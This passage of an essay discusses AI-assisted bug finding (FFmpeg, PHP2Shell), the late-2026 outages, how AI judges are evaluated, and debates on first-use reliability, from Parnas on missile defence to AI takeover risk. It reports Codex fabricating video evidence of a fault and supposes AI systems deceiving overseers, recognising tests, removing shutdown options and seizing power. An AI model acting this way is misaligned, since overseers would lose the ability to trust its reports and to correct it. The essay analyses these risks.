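Finding the rarest faults does little for ordinary reliability. No normal video has 65,536 slices, so repairing FFmpeg made no difference to most of its users. The repair matters because an attacker could create such a video deliberately. AI also helps attackers. Carlini and colleagues asked two models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Some of the labour that AI saves will therefore go into repairing faults that were fairly harmless until AI made them easier to exploit.

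Random testing is still worth doing. Luu (2026), *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, reports that in one programmer's experience it usually found more faults than asking a model to look for them, sooner and with fewer false alarms. This is consistent with Anthropic's results, because most programs have had little random testing and still contain their common faults, whereas people have tested FFmpeg and OpenBSD for decades.

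Most of the faults that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors. These are largely an accidental difficulty in Brooks's sense, because they come from using languages such as C, which let a program write to the wrong part of memory. Memory-safe languages prevent most such errors, though the model also found one in a program written in such a language, in a section where the programmers had switched off the protection.

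### Confirming and repairing the faults

Misuse of memory is also unusually easy to confirm. The tool AddressSanitizer checks a program as it runs and reports any access to memory the program shouldn't touch. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 faults that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them proved to be real.

Rating a fault's severity takes more judgement. Professional reviewers checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. But Luu reports that an acquaintance spent a day sorting through worthless Mythos reports that Anthropic had sent to his employer. Luu found that having independent agents try to reproduce each fault greatly reduced false alarms, so the procedure used with the model may matter as much as the model itself.

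When Carlini and colleagues published their results, programmers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. Most of the reports were only weeks old, so this figure is a poor guide to how many would eventually be repaired, but it does show that finding flaws had become much faster than dealing with them. Anthropic was paying people to check the reports before it sent them on, partly to avoid overwhelming the programmers who would have to repair the flaws.

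### The PHP repairs

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run programs on a web server. One flaw occurred when a request reached its memory limit while PHP was partway through producing data. PHP could then leave the unfinished data behind and later treat it as valid.

People already knew about part of this problem. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that a developer saw the first signs in 2024. The security team designed several repairs, but some would have broken existing programs or given attackers a new way to overload servers, and others needed changes to many extensions that outside programmers maintained. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree. Nobody had yet found a way to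 exploit the flaw, and the few people who understood that part of PHP had other work. The repair stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls a "structural failure".

AI helped end the delay by showing how serious the flaw was. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying cause. Constantin (2026) says in *PHP2Shell* that Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Foundation then made the repair its top priority, but it still took 71 days, with people eventually working through weekends and around the clock.

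Choosing a repair was mostly an essential difficulty. PHP has to keep working with existing programs and extensions, and a better coding tool doesn't remove that requirement. An agent could perhaps have updated the extensions, but their maintainers would still have had to accept the changes.

Human knowledge also helped find the flaw. Calif said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. Months earlier, Calif had recruited a specialist who was well known for his PHP security work twenty years before (Ryan A., 2026, *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP*). The Foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, apparently without learning how serious the flaw was. In November, another fault reopened the same route of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

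AI has also given the security team more reports to review. Between July and mid-October, the team published 15 confirmed flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team group and check reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every repair.

Installing the repairs took more work. News of the flaws leaked before the release, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attack to 17 October. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed.

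About half the vulnerable systems may never get the repair, according to an estimate by the security company Cisco Talos cited in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Another analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive updates. Even so, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, judged that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass website attacks. The search was probably worthwhile despite the emergency it caused, because attackers might otherwise have found the flaws first.

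### The outages of November 2026

A series of large outages the following month led people to ask whether AI was making software less reliable. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations:

| Organisation | Date | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11 November | Partly a failure during a server upgrade, which it traced to a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer |
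| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 November | A malfunction in its network |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug that affected its internal hardware systems |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update |
| Marriott | 17 November | An unspecified technical issue |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Routine maintenance, which the director of national intelligence linked to the PHP repairs |

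Only the NSA's outage has a reported link to AI. The director, Jay Clayton, said that some systems had not come back up after the agency installed the repairs. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites a source who confirmed this and said it was unknown whether AI had found the vulnerability involved. The link is indirect in any case, because the outage came from installing a repair and not from anything an AI system did to the network.

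Microsoft said that neither AI nor agents caused its outage, and the FAA also denied that AI was involved. The evidence that AI was to blame is weak. Tangermann (2026) reports in *The NSA's Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information* that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said someone in the technology industry had told him AI was to blame. The organisations had an interest in denying it, but most of the causes they gave are familiar. Microsoft, Apple and the NSA were all changing working systems, and such changes also caused much of the trouble with Multics at MIT.

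If AI finds many more faults, operators will have to install many more repairs, and some repairs will cause failures. AI could make such failures rarer by testing each repair more thoroughly, but the operator still has to restart the system.

### Cheaper testing and poorer software

Luu thinks it has never been easier to reach a given level of quality, yet he encounters more bugs than he did ten years ago. This is one programmer's impression, but a plausible explanation is that companies can use cheaper programming to produce more software instead of better software. If a team writes five times as much code with half as many faults per line, it ends up with two and a half times as many faults.

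Measurements of AI-written code are mostly too old to settle the question. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Hammond Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, write 1,689 programs in situations where security mistakes are common, and about 40% were vulnerable. In December 2025 CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared 470 changes to open-source programs and found about 1.7 times as many problems in the AI-assisted changes as in the others. However, CodeRabbit used its own tool to count the problems, and the AI-assisted changes may have involved different kinds of work. Neither study covers the models of late 2026.

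Models can also write poor tests. A compiler engineer told Luu that the tests were "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review" but rarely covered the awkward combinations that expose faults. When Luu asked models to write random-testing programs, the programs often found serious faults within minutes but missed basic kinds of input. He could correct this with detailed directions, but giving them requires knowing how to test.

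Luu's standard comes from Centaur, a small processor company where he used to work. Centaur put about 55% of its effort into testing, with about 20 designers, 20 test engineers and some 1,000 machines running tests all the time. It didn't review code by default, but by Luu's account it shipped less than one significant user-visible fault a year. He thinks agents can now make this approach affordable for ordinary software, and he is now comfortable releasing code that no person has read.

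That works only if the tests cover everything that matters. Luu warns that when agents make hundreds or thousands of changes a day, anything the tests don't check quickly gets worse. He has not managed to build a group of agents that keeps improving its own tests without outside information, such as customers' complaints or occasional advice from a person.

Agents can even fabricate the evidence a test is supposed to provide. In 2025 Luu asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to find which change had introduced a fault in a user interface. Codex named a change and produced a video that seemed to show the feature working before that change and failing after it. When Luu tried this himself, he found the agent had made the video in an artificial environment designed to produce that result. An agent could not fake AddressSanitizer's results this way if somebody else ran the tool on the real program.

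### Whether the help carries over to AI models

AI can help make AI products more reliable, because much of every product is conventional software. A coding agent might find faults like the routing error, incorrect chip setting and compiler fault that damaged Claude's answers in 2025. Agents can also prove properties of the software around a model, such as a limit on refunds. But for many of the model's own decisions, no tool detects mistakes automatically, as AddressSanitizer does for memory errors.

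Suppose an airline uses a second model to judge its refund agent. The judge flags 95% of wrong decisions but also flags 5% of right ones, and people then read everything it has flagged. For 10,000 refunds, this gives:

| Agent's reliability | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions flagged | Right decisions flagged | False alarms per real mistake found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 95 | 495 | 5 |
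| 99.9% | 10 | 9.5 | 500 | 53 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 0.95 | 500 | 526 |

For each additional nine of reliability, people must read about ten times as many false alarms per mistake found. This effort grows much as it does with random testing, even though the computing is cheap. A crash detector that almost never raises a false alarm avoids this problem.

A second judge can help. If the agent is 99.9% reliable and the judges make independent mistakes, requiring both to flag a decision would reduce the false alarms from 500 to about 25 and still catch nine of the ten wrong decisions. But models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies, and the judges could also make the same mistake as the agent. If all three misread the airline's rule on bereavement, neither judge would flag the wrong refunds, and the agent would appear more reliable than it was.

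Directed search can help here too. An agent could write thousands of awkward refund requests and look for a type that the refund agent often gets wrong. If it found one with a 20% error rate, the same judge would flag 1,900 wrong decisions in 10,000 requests and only 400 right ones. Developers could then train the model on that type of request, but they would still have to check for side effects elsewhere. To estimate how much the retraining had improved the refund agent's reliability, they would also need to know how often customers make such requests.

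People can measure a judge's accuracy by checking a sample of its decisions, as Anthropic's reviewers did with the severity ratings. But a sample of typical refunds contains few mistakes. By the rule of three, a judge would have to catch about 300 wrong refunds without missing any to show that it misses no more than 1% of them. An agent that is 99.9% reliable would have to handle about 300,000 requests to make that many mistakes, and someone other than the judge would have to find them. Testers could plant 300 wrong refunds instead, but those may be easier to spot than the agent's own mistakes.

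## Systems that must work at first use

Operating systems, telephone switches and Waymo's cars became more reliable partly by failing in use. People could learn from these failures because they survived them and had time to make repairs. Some engineers and AI researchers think that if certain AI systems fail, people will not survive or have time to make repairs. Computer scientists had much the same dispute about missile defence in 1985.

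### Parnas and missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", planned a network of sensors and weapons, many of them in space, that computers would direct against a Soviet attack. The computers would have to work quickly. According to the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a missile's engines burn for several minutes, its warheads then coast among decoys for 20 to 30 minutes, and the final chance to hit them may last only 40 seconds.

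David Parnas, who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, resigned from the programme's computing panel in June 1985. He had no objection to military work. But Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software:

- Programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, and the Soviet Union could change these on the day.
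- An attack would knock out parts of the network that nobody could predict. Software had coped with partial breakdowns only where failures were rare, independent and familiar, there was spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.
- Nobody could calculate the heaviest load in advance, so nobody could be sure that the computers would keep up.
- The system would be larger than any before it, and different groups would keep changing its parts.
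- Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, or repair it during the battle.

The last reason matters most here. Parnas called programming "a trial and error craft", in which people release software once new errors turn up slowly enough to satisfy a manager. Even military software got its final repairs in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and programmers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers.

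He didn't expect better methods to remove the need for this. Since about 1977 he had been rebuilding one Navy program with the best methods academics could offer. The project was supposed to take two to four years and was still going in 1985. He had learned from it that good design depends on experience with similar systems, and nobody had experience of fighting off a nuclear attack.

### Why AI and proof would not help

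Much of the AI of 1985 consisted of rules that programmers collected by interviewing human experts. Parnas thought this dangerous because the experts' rules were inconsistent and incomplete. Programmers added another rule whenever they found a case that the existing ones didn't cover, so the resulting programs were hard to understand or predict. For some missile defense tasks, such as reliably telling a warhead from a decoy in flight, there may have been no experts to interview.

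He objected to program proof because the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and because nobody had a specification of the missile-defence software to prove it against. The first objection is now out of date, since Claude has helped two people verify a whole operating system kernel. The second still holds, because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong.

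Only part of his criticism of AI still applies. Modern models learn from data instead of experts' rules and can do many things that rule-based programs could not. But developers still often find a model's weak points by trying it and then train it on the cases it got wrong, which is closer to the practice he distrusted than to the engineering he wanted.

### The telephone network as a reply

Parnas and his critics appeared before a Senate subcommittee that December. Gordon (1985), in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, reports that Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president of Bell Laboratories, argued that the defence software did not have to be perfect. He gave the example of the telephone network, whose parts often failed but which was more reliable as a whole than any of them. Parnas replied that people used the telephone network constantly, and that it had no enemy trying to make it fail.

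Congress's Office of Technology Assessment later examined the comparison in *SDI* (1988). The report listed features that dependable systems tend to have and checked three systems for them, including Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence system that was never used in battle.

| Feature | Star Wars | Safeguard | Telephone network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and heavy use | No | No | Yes |
| Predictable surroundings | No | No | Yes |
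| Failures cost little | No | No | Yes |
| Stable requirements | No | Yes | Yes |
| Well-understood predecessors | No | Yes | Yes |

Engineers who worked on Bell's switches also rejected the comparison. They wrote to Congress that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, even after rigorous tests. They could take a faulty switch out of service and reroute calls while they repaired it. So although the telephone network is good evidence that large systems can become dependable, it is poor evidence that they can be dependable from first use.

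The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that there was a significant chance of the system failing catastrophically in its first battle, and defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90% of performance. The study's advisory panel included both Parnas and executives of defence contractors. The programme's officials replied that the armed forces had deployed other weapons without testing them as complete systems, including Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis ship defence. These examples count against the claim that untested systems always fail. But Aegis had so far worked only in tests and simulations, so its record was not evidence of how such a system would perform in the kind of battle Parnas had in mind.

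The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, had a better answer. It agreed that software would be the hardest part, and proposed making the parts of the defence depend less on one another so that testers could learn how the whole would perform by trying out small pieces of it. But the group estimated that the defence would need about 20% more interceptors if the battle computers didn't share tracking data while the missiles were rising.

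Loose coordination makes a fault in one part less likely to spread to others, but it doesn't help when every part contains the same wrong assumption. If the programmers had misjudged Soviet decoys, each part would have passed its tests against the imagined decoys and failed against the real ones. The United States never built the system, so nobody found out who was right.

### What high-reliability engineers do

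Some engineers do build things that work the first time. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used to be a physicist at an engineering firm. His colleagues there built missile guidance systems and an instrument package for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. Byrnes did not work on these projects himself, but in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* he describes how such teams work:

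1. They know exactly what the device must do in every situation that matters.
2. They know the conditions it will meet, such as heat, vibration and sabotage.
3. They understand how it works well enough to calculate its performance from the properties of its parts, including what happens when parts break.
4. They compare these calculations with simulations and laboratory tests. A test produces many measurements, not just a pass or a fail, so that a mismatch can expose something the calculations left out.
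5. They rely on the device only after realistic full-scale tests, where these are possible.
6. They check every step of the construction.
7. They employ people who care about getting it right when nobody is watching, and they investigate near misses.

The probe's instruments worked inside the sun's atmosphere, although nobody could test them there beforehand. Engineers could reproduce the heat, vacuum and radiation separately on the ground, and they knew enough physics to predict how the instruments would behave under all three at once. Parnas had argued that such predictions are possible less often for software, because a small change in input can completely change what a program does.

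Byrnes thinks engineers cannot apply this list to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for example, found and run a company by itself for years. They could not meet even the first requirement, a specification. In 1994 nobody could have written Jeff Bezos a specification for Amazon, because much of what it later did, such as cloud computing, didn't yet exist as a business. An AI that could build such a company would be valuable because nobody would have to tell it what to do.

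He also thinks something like the list is indispensable, because AI systems will at some point have their first real opportunity to take power irreversibly, and they will have to behave well then. He calls the practices the bare minimum for making a new system work the first time in a new situation. He suspects a useful specification would describe an AI's motives instead of its actions, but he admits he doesn't know how to write one or test against it.

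### Whether a long specification would help

Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam, whom he identifies as OpenAI's head of mission alignment. In posts from 2021 and 2022 that Byrnes quotes, Achiam wrote that AI developers would succeed if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions. He thought people worried about human extinction had made a very foolish mistake by rejecting those practices. He wanted hundreds of pages specifying, for each area of use, how a model should behave and how much error was acceptable.

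AI companies have since moved in Achiam's direction. One commenter on the essay points out that much of the safety work on today's chatbots consists of writing such a document, which gets longer as the models become more capable. People who distrust abstract arguments about the future will naturally expect this to continue.

Byrnes answers that a clever AI obeying only the letter of its rules will find loopholes, however many rules there are, while one that obeys their spirit could be given a single rule not to do bad things.

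The second half of the dilemma seems wrong to me as a general claim about rules, and the refund agent shows why.

Even a well-meaning agent cannot guess whether an airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours or 48, so somebody has to write the rule down. But a specification of what people want doesn't show that the agent will comply in situations its developers never tried, so Byrnes's objection still holds on that point.

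Other commenters suggest ways to use ordinary engineering without specifying everything an AI should do:

- **Narrow tasks.** Developers could aim for 99.99% reliability at something limited, such as resisting a particular kind of attack. Car makers likewise build safe brakes without solving every problem that traffic causes. Byrnes replies that such reliability may not survive a change of conditions, as with the car on the indoor track.
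- **Redundancy.** A commenter who used to build large computer networks points out that a data centre would run many AIs. If 99.9% of them behave well, they could keep the rest in check, much as institutions cope with some dishonest staff. This works only if the failures are mostly independent, and copies of one model tend to fail together.
- **Named hazards.** Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 missile-defence programs, has developed methods for preventing industrial accidents. Engineers list the outcomes they must prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then design the system to stay out of those conditions. Another commenter proposes a switch, disconnected from any network, that cuts a data centre's power.

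The last approach is the most practical, because a switch is simple enough to test thoroughly. But a switch protects only against hazards that somebody has thought of, and only if somebody notices the danger in time to use it.

Safety mechanisms can also fail. The Office of Technology Assessment describes an early Space Shuttle launch that NASA had to postpone 20 minutes before lift-off. The Shuttle had four computers running the same program and a fifth running a different one as a backup, and the backup could not synchronise with the others.

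### One chance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the argument furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can test their methods of control only on AI that is too weak to defeat them, but the methods have to work on AI that is strong enough to. If the methods fail then, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. The claim is conditional, and Soares told PBS's *Think with Krys Boyd* that they had fought their publisher to have "would" instead of "will" in the subtitle because people can still change course.

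A system that can be repaired remotely can still be lost if a failure cuts off the means of repair. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* opens with the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander whose battery began to degrade after six years on Mars. In November 1982, engineers sent new software meant to help the battery, but it overwrote data that the lander used to point its antenna, and NASA never regained contact. AI developers can currently retrain a model or shut it down, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a sufficiently capable AI would deliberately take those options away.

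Even if AI improves in steps, fixing each model's faults before building the next may not be enough to make the next one safe. Byrnes compares this approach to worrying that a large nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and testing one a tenth of the size, then one two-tenths of the size, and so on. A series of safe explosions wouldn't show that the next would be safe. The comparison is a little unfair to gradual testing, since physicists could measure at each step whether they were approaching the danger. But they would need a theory to know what to measure, and AI researchers don't yet have one for how a model's behavior changes as it becomes more powerful.

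### The case for gradual repair

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers, expect people to have many chances to correct AI. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argues that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple methods that were decades old.

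Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to prove itself in unimportant jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let a similar system run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an AI might behave well only until it gained power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on throughout, by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems to help detect deception.

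One of their own examples shows how this process can fail. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. So hospitals had adopted a faulty system for a job where mistakes can kill. But researchers did discover the fault, which supports the view that people can find and correct such mistakes after deployment.

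They also argue that the market rewards caution, since Waymo overtook Cruise and Uber, which had taken more risks. This is a small sample, and Tesla, which they put among the less cautious companies, has expanded its driverless service since they wrote. They exclude military AI from their analysis, although it is the case closest to the one Parnas described, in which a rival's progress might push a government to rely on a system it could not test realistically.

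In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, takes a position between the two sides. He compares AI with commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, or seven nines of reliability. Airlines and regulators achieved this without a complete theory of what could go wrong. But it took 50 years for deaths per passenger-kilometre to fall by a factor of about 100, or roughly 25 years for each factor of ten.

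Barak names two limits to his comparison of AI with aviation. AI won't have 50 years to become safe, because it may go from the equivalent of a bicycle to a spaceship in ten. Its safety is also harder to measure. Airlines can count safe landings, but no single number would show whether a general AI was getting safer, because it can go wrong in as many ways as people can. For both reasons, he rejects the idea that AI will become safe on its own as it spreads.

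He also rejects the idea of a single moment after which everything depends on one AI. He expects abilities to improve unevenly and many organisations to have powerful systems at once, so the harm one system could do would depend on how strong the others were. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today other countries can contain it. This argument depends on most of the powerful systems behaving well. If they share a fault, having many of them gives less protection.

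### Whether the trials resemble the real thing

Much of this dispute depends on whether trials before deployment resemble the situations that matter most. The airline's refund agent is an easy case because its developers can test it on copies of last month's requests, and if it pays the wrong passenger, the airline loses some money and corrects the agent. In Parnas's case, the tests could not resemble the battle, and nobody would have had time for repairs. Aviation is between these cases because a crash cannot be undone for the people on board, but investigators can learn from it before the next flight.

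A general AI agent can pass a large test and still cause serious harm every day once it is widely used. Suppose one task in 100,000 gives an agent a real opportunity to do serious harm, and the agent takes one such opportunity in ten. A test of 30,000 typical tasks has about a 26% chance of including any such opportunity and about a 3% chance of showing any harm. If a company then runs 100,000 agents that each do 100 tasks a day, they will meet about 100 opportunities and cause harm about ten times a day.

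A gradual release would help a lot if people could recover from each incident. With only 100 agents at first, the company should expect about one incident every 100 days, and it could investigate each one before adding more agents. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this process. If the first incident could be irreversible, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, the agents would have to be reliable before even the small release.

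Staged tests can help, but a model may recognise them. The most dangerous situations are also hard to stage faithfully, because a faithful test of whether an AI would take over a company's computers would have to give it a real opportunity to do so.

The fourth practice on Byrnes's list suggests a way to make progress on the disagreement. Before each trial, developers could predict in numbers how a new model will behave in a setting unlike those in its training, then compare the prediction with the result. If the predictions stayed accurate as the settings grew stranger and the models more capable, developers would have more reason to trust predictions about situations that nobody can rehearse. Frequent surprises in harmless settings would be a reason to keep AI out of any job where its first serious mistake could be impossible to recover from.
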